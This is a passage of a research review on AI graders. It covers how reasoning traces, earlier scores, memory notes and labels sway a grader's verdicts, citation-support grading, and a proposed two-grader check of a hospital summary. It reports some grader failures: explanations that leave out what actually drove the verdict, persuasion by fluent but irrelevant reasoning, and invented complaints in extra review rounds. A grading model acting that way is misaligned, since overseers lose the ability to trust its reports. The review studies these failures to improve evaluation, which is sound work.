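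Reasoning can also give a grader information it needs. When GPT-4o saw only DeepSeek-V3.1's answers to the grade-school maths problems, it rejected about a third of the correct ones, probably because it had to reply before it could do the calculation. When it also saw the working, it rejected about 2%. Seeing the working made GPT-4o more lenient, but this was justified because its task was to judge whether the answers were correct.

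Tu, Ni and Bi tested what makes reasoning convincing by inserting four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. With the statements at the start, the share of answers that Qwen3-8B passed as a grader fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. The statements had much less effect at the end, where Qwen3-8B passed 86.0% and GPT-4o passed 39.2%. False statements at the start lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate further, to 47.6%, but GPT-4o passed slightly more answers with four false statements than with four true ones.

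The researchers conclude that graders rely on fluency. But a sudden remark about the Earth's orbit also suggests that the generator was confused, which is a fair reason to doubt its answer. The graders also sometimes became too strict. When the true statements came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1% of the answers, although 44.8% were correct.

Arguments written by models sway people too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 plausibility ratings from people and 13,600 from models for answers to common-sense questions. Arguments for an answer raised people's average ratings and arguments against it lowered them, and models responded similarly. People already have the common sense to answer such questions, so the arguments probably persuaded them rather than telling them anything new.

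A bare assurance may affect a grader differently than an argument does. The more elaborate procedural traces that Chen and colleagues tested made some graders stricter. A note saying "I checked the readmissions claim against the report" might therefore raise the hospital summary's score only a little, while a paragraph arguing that the programme works might raise it a lot.

In all of these experiments, graders judged whether an answer was true or plausible, not whether it gave the reader any support. A grader told to check for support should have failed every answer that was just a name, with or without seeing the reasoning, because a name alone gives the reader no support.

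### Reviewing in the same conversation or a fresh one

Many people ask a model to check its own writing in the same conversation, where it can still see the request and everything it wrote along the way. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether the same model does better in a fresh session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean, including code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, one of them an omission, when Opus 4.6 reviewed it three times in each of four conditions.

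Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its complaints that matched a planted error.

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Complaints per text | F1 | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | The whole conversation | 5.6 | 27.1% | 20% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 5.5 | 21.7% | 14% |
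| Fresh session with the request | The request and the text | 4.3 | 23.8% | 13% |
| Fresh session | Only the text | 4.5 | 28.6% | 19% |

The fresh session scored slightly higher than a single review in the same session, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Its advantage was clear only over the second review in the same session (p = 0.004). Reviewers caught omissions about equally often whether they had the whole conversation or only the text, and they complained more with the conversation. These results show no sign that the conversation made reviewers lenient.

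But the experiment is a weak test of the hypothesis. The omissions it tested were of content, such as a function in a program, rather than of evidence for a claim. Opus 4.6 also planted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation presumably contained nothing that would make them look justified, whereas the notes behind the hospital summary might make an error in it look justified.

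### Why Song withdrew a stronger claim

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beat a single same-session review (p = 0.008). When Song went back to the records for later work, Song found that the test had used only the first of the three runs, and that the fresh session scored highest only in that run. It scored 37.2% there, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two.

The other problem was that, in one same-session run, 92% of the complaints appeared word for word in the script that had written the results files. Song couldn't confirm that they were real output from the model, so Song excluded the run. It had scored only 19.4%, and excluding it raised the same-session average from about 24.5% to 27.1%. With the run included, the fresh session's advantage over all three runs would still have been significant (p = 0.043), so the original conclusion depended on data that nobody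 could check. The remaining records of Opus 4.6's reviews don't include its raw output either.

The two sets of reviews also differed in ways other than whether the reviewer saw the conversation. Reviews in fresh sessions were in English and those in the same session were in Korean, while the program that matched complaints to planted errors relied partly on Korean descriptions. In a later analysis of the same data, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) points out that only the same-session reviewer saw the original request. Seeing the request may itself affect the review, because the reviewer can then check the text against its instructions and neglect other faults. There is little evidence for this. When Song withheld the request from three reviewers made by other developers, F1 changed by −0.2, 2.2 and 3.0 points, and Song didn't test whether these changes were more than chance.

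Changing the model affected which errors a reviewer found more than changing the context did. Of the errors that turned up in either a fresh or a same-session review by Opus 4.6, about 60% turned up in both, which is as much overlap as between two reviews in the same condition. Between Opus 4.6 and the other models tested, the overlap was 37% to 46%. One fresh review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6.

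Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Even so, the overlaps suggest that a reviewer's blind spots come mostly from its weights, so a fresh session doesn't remove them.

### Asking for another round

Human reviewers often question the writer and then reread the text. Song tried this in a follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), with every review in a fresh session and nearly all in Korean. A single review scored an F1 of 37.6%, higher than before because Song had improved the matching program. Adding a second round, in which the reviewer also saw its earlier questions and an author's answers, lowered the score to 30.3%.

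The second round did uncover more errors. Reviewers found 3.03 planted errors per text instead of 2.64, but their false alarms rose from 5.23 to 8.47. Song's explanation is that a request for new findings pushes the reviewer to invent problems once it has run out of real ones. Someone who worries much more about missed omissions than about false alarms might still want the second round. (Some of the false alarms may also have been real faults, because Song counted only the planted ones as correct.)

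The author's answers made no significant difference; a second round with only the questions scored 29.3%. However, this was a weak test of shared context, because the "author" was a new session that had seen only the text and the questions and so had no private knowledge to pass on. The answers also sometimes distracted the reviewer. In one case from a pilot, three of the reviewer's four new complaints were about the answers, not the text.

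### Does a model go easier on its own work?

Some models correct a user's mistake but leave the same mistake alone when it appears in their own turn. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this the self-correction blind spot. In a simple example, the claim that 1 + 1 is 3 appears either in the user's message or as the model's own reply. The model corrects the user, but when the claim is in its own reply, it ends its turn without comment. Tsui measures the blind spot as

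blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is in its own turn rather than in the user's message. A model that was right 80% of the time after the user's error but 28% of the time after the same error in its own turn would have a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that don't reason step by step before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, so the models clearly had the knowledge to correct many of these errors.

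This may not tell us much about graders. Tsui planted the errors, so the models hadn't made them and were reacting to where the text appeared in the conversation. The models also weren't asked to check the text, only given the chance to continue it. Tsui attributes the problem to training examples, which rarely show a model correcting itself. Reasoning models, whose training includes many corrections, had a small or even negative blind spot. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they really had made when those errors appeared in a user's message.

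When models are told to judge their own answers, they don't seem especially lenient. Tu, Ni and Bi found that Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its answers when it judged each one straight after giving it, and 61.7% when it graded them in a separate call with the reasoning visible. Self-review can even be too strict. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct. Self-review led to only one useful repair for every 6.6 rejections, compared with one for every 2.3 for a reviewer from a different family of models, and brought no significant gain in accuracy.

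A model may also stick to an earlier answer because it is in the context, regardless of who wrote it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model received a short note naming the correct answer to a question it had got wrong. The model corrected 80.2% of its wrong answers when it started afresh, but only 23.3% when its earlier reasoning and answer appeared as its previous turn. Including that turn also made the model less likely to abandon right answers after bad advice, and most of this effect didn't depend on the text being the model's own. This looks more like anchoring than favouring one's own work. Adding a sound explanation to the note raised the share of corrections to 71.4%, even when the earlier turn was included.

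### Anchoring on earlier scores

Systems that revise a text several times often keep its earlier scores in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this on eight graders, which scored 20 texts of moderate to good quality from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers picked that score at random between 0 and just under 4, so it carried no information about the text, but nothing in the prompt indicated this.

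Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores with these details than without them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it scored at least 4, the threshold for acceptance, fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

The size of the prior score seems to matter less than its presence. For one piece of creative writing, prior scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had nearly the same effect on GPT-4.1's scores. The prompt that included the prior score also included an attempt number, so the score may not be responsible for the whole drop.

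All the prior scores were below the threshold for acceptance, so we know that low scores can make graders stricter, but not that high scores would make them lenient. A second test shows that seeing an earlier verdict can make a grader less likely to correct an error. GPT-4.1 rechecked 222 messages that another model had miscategorized when checking them against a company's rules. It corrected 21.6% of the mistakes when it didn't see the earlier category and 11.3% when it did.

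Warnings helped GPT-4.1 on one task but not on another. On 219 messages that the first model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when it was shown a false earlier category. A warning to disregard that category removed the drop. The same kind of warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, and an instruction to reason step by step increased the drop in the score from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

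A conversation can also affect how strict a grader is without mentioning a score. Some assistants keep notes from earlier conversations, and *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested how such notes affected five recent models on new tasks. Notes about being empathetic made the models prefer the user's poem over a better one more often, by 26 to 35 percentage points. Notes about being rigorous had the opposite effect. Without notes, no model reported flaws in more than 4% of sound arguments, but with the notes about rigour, Claude Sonnet 5 reported flaws in 64.5%. Most of these notes (92%) contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, so the models may have treated them as instructions. A grader that can see the writer's conversation could likewise adopt a standard that the user set for some other purpose.

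### Why the grader's reasons may not settle the question

A grader's explanation may not reveal why it passed a text, because graders often leave out what influenced their verdicts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six graders choose the better of two responses and briefly explain the choice. The researchers labelled each response, for example as dating from 1950 or from 2025, and then swapped the labels. The responses stayed the same, so a grader that judged them on their quality should have made the same choice both times.

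The table shows some of the results. The shift is the percentage-point change in how often the grader chose the first response when the labels swapped places. Positive numbers mean a preference for the recent or educated author. The last column gives the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

| Grader | Label | Task | Shift | Explanations that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Recent or old | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
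| Claude 3 Haiku | Recent or old | Creative writing | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Recent or old | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Educated or uneducated author | Creative writing | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | −3 | 46% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku never mentioned the dates in their explanations, although the dates had changed many of their choices. Qwen3-235B often mentioned the author's ethnicity, which hardly affected its choices. A grader's stated reasons can therefore differ from what influenced its choice. This may be partly because the graders gave their choice before their reason. All six graders are also fairly old models.

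A grader of the hospital summary might likewise write that the claim is "clear and well supported", whether it had read the trial figures in the notes, been persuaded by the notes' argument or copied an earlier verdict. Changing one part of the context at a time would better show which of these had happened. A researcher could give the grader notes containing the 12% and 18% figures and, in a separate call, equally fluent notes with arguments for the programme but no figures. If only the notes with figures raised the pass rate, the most likely cause would be shared knowledge. If both raised it equally, the most likely cause would be persuasion. Placing the same summary in the grader's own turn or in the user's message would test for favouritism, and adding a random high or low score would test for anchoring.

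## How can a grader be set up to check both the source and the text?

The most promising design uses two graders and a fixed rule that combines their answers. One grader reads only what the reader will have and reports what is missing, while the other compares each claim with the source. Experiments support several parts of this design, but the complete design is a proposal. A single grader has trouble doing both jobs because it needs the source to tell whether a claim is grounded, but seeing the source may make it miss what the text leaves out.

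The table compares the main protocols. None of them settles whether a claim is true, because the source itself may be wrong.

| Protocol | What the grader sees | What it can answer | Typical error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone, in a fresh session | The text | Does the text state its justification? | Demands support that the reader doesn't need | One short call per text |
| Text with cited passages | A claim and the passages it cites | Could the reader confirm the claim from its citation? | Accepts passages on the same topic as support | One call per citation |
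| Stand-alone claims | One rewritten claim, usually with passages | Does a passage support this claim? | The rewriting adds or loses information | One extra call per text, then one per claim |
| Full source with a required quotation | The text and the whole source | Is the claim grounded? | Evidence in the source hides its absence from the text | Long calls |
| Formal or entailment checker | Stated premises and a conclusion | Does the conclusion follow from those premises? | Rejects sound but informal support | Very cheap, apart from any translation |

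### Reading the text alone

The simplest way to put a grader in the reader's position is to open a new session and give the grader only the text, a description of the intended reader and a question. In Song's experiments, a reviewer in a new session found about as many planted errors as one in the original session, so a new session doesn't seem to make a grader better at finding errors. But it does prevent the grader from using evidence in the generator's notes or documents. The grader can still use what it learned in training, so this method should work best on material the model can't have learned, such as an unpublished report.

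What graders are asked also matters. Madiraju's graders passed most solutions that had a step deleted, but they were asked only whether the answer followed. Madiraju recommends testing an explicit instruction to check that every step is there. That would direct graders to the right question, but new wording may not be enough. In Fox and colleagues' tests on medical notes, graders improved when they listed the facts and then looked for each one, not when the question was reworded. The list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and giving a separate yes-or-no verdict on each fact accounted for the rest.

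For the hospital summary, this suggests replacing the question "is every needed step stated?" with two smaller tasks. The grader first lists what the reader would need to know to believe that the discharge programme cut readmissions, such as the size of the fall and what the hospital compared it with. For each item, it then quotes the words in the summary that supply it, or writes "none". This goes a little beyond the evidence, because Fox and colleagues' graders built their lists from a transcript, while a grader with only the summary has to work out the list from the claim.

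Specific questions may also make graders more consistent. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same 26 answers on four criteria. Their rankings were similar for whether an answer combined findings from at least two papers (a correlation of 0.81), but almost unrelated for how well grounded an answer was overall (0.04). With only four criteria, the study can't establish that specificity caused the difference.

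Extra steps in a prompt can also make a model's responses worse. Madiraju told a small model to decide whether to answer, query or reject each question before responding. The model's accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was only one prompt and one model, but it is a reason to test a new procedure before relying on it.

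### Following the citation

In citation grading, a grader checks whether the cited passage supports the sentence that cites it. This is the best-studied way to distinguish claims that some document supports from claims that the reader can check. A grader that sees only the cited passage can't use evidence from elsewhere in the source.

Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. TREC is a long-running evaluation of search systems, organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Forty-five systems answered questions on 36 topics and cited web passages for their sentences. GPT-4o saw one sentence at a time with the first passage it cited, and chose between full, partial and no support. The prompt suggested a version of the "according to" test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed. A sentence with no citation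 automatically got "no support", so the hospital sentence would fail however well the annual report supported it.

Full support counts as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. The scores for a whole answer are

precision = total support / number of citations checked

recall = total support / number of sentences

Suppose a hospital summary has four sentences. One cites a page that fully supports it, another cites a page that partly supports it, and two cite nothing. If partial support counts as half, precision over the two cited sentences is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75, but recall over all four is only 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. Precision alone would not show that citations are missing. One baseline system built on GPT-4o scored 0.654 on precision and 0.401 on recall, so roughly two in five of its sentences cited nothing.

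GPT-4o seemed more lenient than the human assessors, but their labels weren't clearly better. On 6,742 sentences that people judged from scratch, GPT-4o chose "no support" 1,211 times and people chose it 2,338 times. They agreed on 56% of the sentences. Another person rejudged a sample of these disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o on 51% and with the original assessors on 31%. The original assessors had often overlooked evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage.

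In other cases, human assessors overrated the support. One sentence said that Taylor Swift started dating Harry Styles soon after she broke up with Conor Kennedy. The assessor chose "full support", although the cited passage didn't support the sentence. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on their memory of the topic. If so, people can make the mistake that this report's hypothesis attributes to AI graders. GPT-4o's mistakes included choosing "partial support" when a passage only shared the sentence's theme, and ignoring the end of a sentence.

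On other topics, assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of the rise may be due to anchoring on GPT-4o's label, though the topics also differed. People who check an AI grader should therefore record their own verdict before seeing the grader's.

Citation grading seems more reliable for comparing systems than for judging a single text. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that GPT-OSS 120B ranked whole systems much as NIST's assessors did, but that its scores on individual questions varied more.

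Cost also limits the method. Systems in the 2024 evaluation could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the graders checked only the first. A sentence lost marks unfairly if its evidence was only in a later passage.

Cutting a passage short can distort a grader's verdicts even more. Cochran's scoring script accidentally cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters, but the passages from one of the two systems were typically about 2,500 characters long. With the full passages, the same grader changed its verdict on 57 of that system's 132 cited claims, and the share it called supported rose from 18.9% to 53.8%. Repeating the test with the shortened passages changed only 19 verdicts, so random variation explains only part of the difference.

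Even with full passages, Cochran's grader, GPT-5.4, was stricter than people. Two annotators judged 78% of a sample of those claims to be supported. Across the full sample of 100 claims from both systems, every remaining disagreement was over a claim that the annotators accepted and the grader labelled partly supported or contradicted. GPT-4o, by contrast, erred towards leniency in the TREC evaluation, so a developer needs a sample of human labels to find out whether a particular grader is too strict or too lenient.

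### Cited passages or everything retrieved?

A system usually retrieves more passages than it cites, so a grader can check a sentence against the cited passages alone or against everything retrieved. The same sentence can fail one check and pass the other. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, recorded both kinds of information for answers from public search and research systems. They filled in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source that the answer listed:

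C(i, j) = 1 if statement i cites source j, and 0 otherwise

F(i, j) = 1 if source j supports statement i, and 0 otherwise

A statement is grounded in the listed sources if F is 1 anywhere in its row. The reader can confirm it from a citation only if C and F are both 1 for the same source. In the hospital example, a summary might list the annual report and a press release as sources. If the sentence about readmissions cites only the press release, which doesn't mention the trial, the sentence is grounded in the annual report but its citation doesn't support it. A grader with both documents might still pass the sentence.

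Such failures are common. The share of citations that supported their statements ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The grader's verdicts correlated only moderately with human labels (0.62 on 100 checks), so these figures are approximate. Filling in the support grid also takes a lot of computation, because the grader has to compare every statement with every source. An answer with 20 statements and 15 sources needs 300 comparisons, and the whole audit needed about 80,000.

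A grader with more material to search can also more easily find something that looks like support. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported claims, 47 contained a value that was in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure, run or statistic. A grader that searched the files for a matching number would find one for most of these claims and might wrongly pass them. The claims are false as well as badly sourced, so searching more widely could hide real errors.

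A good overall score doesn't guarantee good citations either. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations to real publications in answers to biomedical questions. A grader found that 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper (10.6% according to a different grader). The study detected no link between wrong citations and whether the answer was otherwise grounded.

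There is also a case for showing the grader everything retrieved. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, point out that a grader limited to the cited passages can't tell whether the system ignored a better one. For example, an answer about Newton's first law cites the script of a science-fiction film. The citation gets full marks because the script supports the claim, even though a physics book would have been more credible. A grader might also penalise a citation that only partly supports a claim, even though nothing better was available. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) similarly warns that a system can score well on support while citing the wrong sources. It therefore multiplies the support score by the share of the right sources that the system cited.

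To measure how much this matters, Xu, Qi and colleagues had people read all the retrieved passages and then correct the citations in 1,200 answers. Of their annotations, 67.8% kept an existing citation, 11.3% added a citation for missing evidence, and 6.7% added one to make a supported claim more credible. The 11.3% may overstate how often answers failed to cite evidence that was in the passages, because annotators could also mark facts that appeared in none of them.

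Their own GPT-4o grader, which saw everything retrieved, also matched human ratings better. Its scores for individual sentences correlated with the ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the best grader that checked only cited passages. But when they excluded sentences without citations, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.46. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from deciding which uncited sentences needed a citation. The human raters had also read everything retrieved, so their ratings may favour a grader that did the same.

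Seeing all the retrieved material helps a grader judge whether the system chose its sources well. Seeing only the cited passages is better for judging whether the reader can check a claim, because commercial search tools often show users only the cited sources.

A claim can cite its source correctly without showing the reader the evidence. For example, "The discharge programme cut readmissions (annual report, page 31)" would pass citation grading but gives no figures. That may be enough for an auditor who will open the report, but a patient who won't open it needs the figures in the text.

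The position of a citation matters too. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) discusses an answer to the question of how long Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has citations for the word "novel" and for the title, which the question already gave, but none for "three months", the information the user asked for. Counting citations would miss this problem. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a more precise check, which separately scores whether the answer cites the right document, whether it picks the right extract, and whether that extract supports the claim.

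### Rewriting claims to stand alone

Sentences that depend on their neighbours are hard to check one at a time. A grader that sees only "It also cut readmissions" can't determine what "it" refers to. One remedy is to split the text into separate claims and rewrite each so that it makes sense alone, as in "The hospital's discharge programme cut readmissions". The grader then compares each claim with a passage.

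Splitting a sentence into separate claims also exposes any that its citation doesn't support. Xu, Qi and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says a network hub repeats everything it receives, while a switch can direct traffic. The sentence has one citation, which supports only the part about the hub, but a reader may trust both parts because of it.

But the rewriting can add information. If the model that rewrites the claims has the annual report, it might turn the hospital sentence into "The discharge programme cut thirty-day readmissions from 18% to 12%". That is clearer and correct, but it isn't in the summary, so the grader would be judging a better text than the one the reader has. The rewriting model should therefore see only the text. In Cochran's experiment, the model that split answers into claims also saw the first 600 characters of each source, although nothing in the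 results suggests that it borrowed from them.

Rewriting can also remove justification. If one sentence of the summary gave the rates of 12% and 18% and the next concluded that the programme worked, the conclusion would look unjustified on its own. Xu, Qi and colleagues' annotators found that 9.3% of sentences rested entirely on earlier sentences in the same answer. A grader therefore needs the whole text to judge stated justification, even if it gives its verdicts one claim at a time. Stand-alone claims are better suited to checking grounding.

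### Requiring a quotation

A grader with the full source can make its verdicts easier to check by quoting the evidence for each one. *InsightRAG* (2026), a system that writes literature surveys, gives its grader one claim and the complete text of one cited paper. The grader must identify the strongest passage and its page, and may not use outside knowledge or infer support from the title. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, a similar requirement to cite a numbered source sentence reduced false alarms.

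Scoring details can undo some of this strictness. *InsightRAG* counts partially supported claims as supported in its headline figure, including claims that overstate what the paper found. The prompt in *WinSyn* tells the grader to mark common knowledge as supported even if no passage mentions it. This keeps the grader from marking facts like the boiling point of water as unsupported, but it also makes the grader guess what everyone knows, and people guess badly at this when they know the answer themselves.

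An ordinary program can confirm that a quotation is genuine. Bąba and Chudziak's tests of argument graphs include a check that each statement's text occurs in the source. Their program was more than a thousand times faster than a language-model reviewer, which took 2.8 seconds per graph. The program also gives the same result every time, whereas the reviewer gave inconsistent verdicts on 6.2% of the correct graphs when it reviewed them three times. But matching words doesn't show whether a genuine quotation supports the claim.

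A quotation from the source also does not show that the text contains the evidence. A grader could pass the hospital sentence and correctly quote the trial results from the annual report. A simple remedy is to require two quotations, one from the source and one from the text. For the hospital sentence, the grader would have nothing to quote from the summary except the claim itself. This remedy is a reasonable extension of the published methods, but those studies did not test it.

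### Checkers that accept only stated premises

A formal checker accepts a step only if the stated premises entail it, so it can't fill a gap from general knowledge. In Wu and colleagues' system, the language model that translates a proof for Prover9 also turns phrases such as "from the previous step" into explicit references. Prover9 can then check each step using only the premises the step cites, and the conclusion using only the premises the proof used.

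The translation is the weak point, because a model that is making references explicit could also insert a missing premise, and Prover9 would then verify a proof that the generator never wrote. This doesn't seem to have happened often, since the system's judgments closely matched those of human annotators with either of two translation models.

Formal checking is less suitable for ordinary prose, where evidence makes a claim likely without proving it. Readmission rates of 12% and 18% don't prove that the programme worked, because the two groups might have differed in some other way. A formal checker would reject the hospital's claim even if the summary included every figure.

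Entailment models are more flexible. They estimate the probability that one passage supports another, and *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* counts a claim as supported when that probability is at least 0.5. They take little compute to run, but the one that Kumar and colleagues built often rejected correct paraphrases. Developers normally use these models to compare a claim with a source, but could also use them to test whether the rest of the claim's own text contains the evidence. The hospital sentence would fail this test because nothing else in the summary is about readmissions.

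### Removing information or telling the grader to ignore it

Earlier evidence favours removing information over telling a model to ignore it. Zhang's role-playing models stopped leaking secrets when the prompt no longer contained them. Christian and Mazor found that telling models to disregard a person's race and gender moved their verdicts further from the ones they gave without that information. Neither experiment was about missing evidence, but removing a source from a grading prompt is easy and prevents the grader from borrowing from it.

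The grader's own knowledge is harder to handle because a developer can't remove it. Instructions such as the one in *InsightRAG* are the only option, and they probably work only in part. When Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4o false references, it lost less accuracy if it was told to rely only on the reference, but it still lost some.

Removing material from the grader's context can go too far, as Cochran's shortened passages show. The grader should not see documents that the reader won't have, but it should see the full text of any passage the reader could look up. Otherwise it will report available evidence as missing.

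### Two graders and a fixed rule

Some systems divide the work between specialised graders. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which writes and checks scientific papers, has one grader for citations and another for claims that go beyond their evidence. In a test with planted errors, the graders caught every wrong citation and every exaggerated claim in all three runs. They raised no false alarms about the untouched citations and only two about the untouched claims. Both concerned explanations that the paper being checked argued for but hadn't measured, so a careful human reviewer might have raised them too.

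The design proposed here divides the work by what each grader can see. The "reader grader" sees only the summary, and the "source grader" also sees the annual report. The check has four steps:

1. The reader grader gets the summary and a description of the reader, such as a board member who won't open the annual report. It lists what that reader would need for each claim and quotes the words in the summary that supply it.
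2. A program confirms that the quotations occur in the summary and saves the verdicts.
3. The source grader gets the summary and the annual report, but not the reader grader's verdicts. It says whether the report supports each claim, quotes the evidence, and notes any restriction that the summary has dropped.
4. A program combines the two sets of verdicts with a fixed rule.

The rule for each claim is:

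| | Source supports the claim | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Text gives the reader enough | Pass | Correct or remove the claim |
| Text leaves out something needed | Add the missing evidence | Remove the claim |

The next table applies the rule to four invented sentences.

| Sentence in the summary | Reader grader | Source grader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The discharge programme cut readmissions." | No figures or comparison | Supported by the trial | Add the figures |
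| "Patient satisfaction rose from 71% to 84%." | Figures present | The report says 71% to 74% | Correct the figure |
| "The programme saved £2 million." | No basis for the estimate | Not in the report | Remove |
| "In a trial of 1,000 patients, 12% of those in the programme returned within thirty days, against 18% of the others." | Figures and comparison present | Supported | Pass |

Each grader catches a problem that the other would miss. The reader grader would accept the satisfaction figures, because a precise but wrong figure looks just like good evidence. The source grader would pass the first sentence, because the trial does support it.

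Most importantly, the rule never lets evidence in the source override a complaint that the text lacks it. A third language model that read both sets of verdicts and gave an overall judgment might do so, because it would learn from the source grader that the trial exists and could then excuse its absence from the summary. A program that applies the rule can't make that mistake. In ContextualJudgeBench, Xu and colleagues also use a fixed order of criteria to decide between two responses, but they consider completeness only when the responses are equally faithful, whereas this rule requires a claim to pass both checks.

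The graders will sometimes disagree in ways the simple rule doesn't cover. If the trial included only patients over seventy, the fourth sentence would look complete to the reader grader, but the source grader would detect the missing restriction. A dropped restriction should therefore fail a claim even if the reader grader passes it. *ScientistCrew* gives some reason to think a grader can catch such an omission, because one of its planted errors extended a result from one dataset to two.

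The reader grader may also flag as missing something that the source doesn't contain, such as whether the hospital assigned patients to the programme at random. A generator told to "add the missing evidence" might invent it. After the program has saved both sets of verdicts, the source grader should look for each missing item in the source. If it isn't there, the generator should either note in the summary that the report doesn't give this information or weaken the claim.

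A harder conflict arises when the reader grader requests support that few readers would want, such as a citation for the number of beds. The source grader can't settle this because it depends on what matters to the reader, and graders may not agree about that. Fox and colleagues had two leading models rate the importance of the same medical details, and their ratings agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models given written criteria reached 0.66, but this was a different pair rating a different set of details, so the criteria may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a developer should probably write down which kinds of claim need evidence instead of leaving that to the grader.

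False alarms also add up across claims and graders. If two graders each wrongly object to 5% of sound claims, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a summary of ten sound claims gets at least one false complaint is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The system should therefore send back individual complaints rather than reject the whole summary.

The evidence for these choices is uneven. Experiments support listing items before checking them, grading citations separately and using programs for exact checks. Hiding the source from the reader grader is based on experiments on other tasks. The description of the reader and the rule for combining verdicts are reasonable choices rather than experimental findings. A developer could test them by deleting evidence from complete summaries and comparing how often the two-grader system and a single grader that sees everything detect the deletions,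 at the same rate of false alarms.

Two graders cost more than one, but a program can save money by rejecting invented quotations and missing citations before any model reads the text. Each grader can also do its listing and checking in one call. Fox and colleagues' single-call version cost roughly a tenth as much per note as their version with separate calls, and it caught more omissions but raised more false alarms. Putting both graders in the same call would save more, but the reader grader would then see the annual report.
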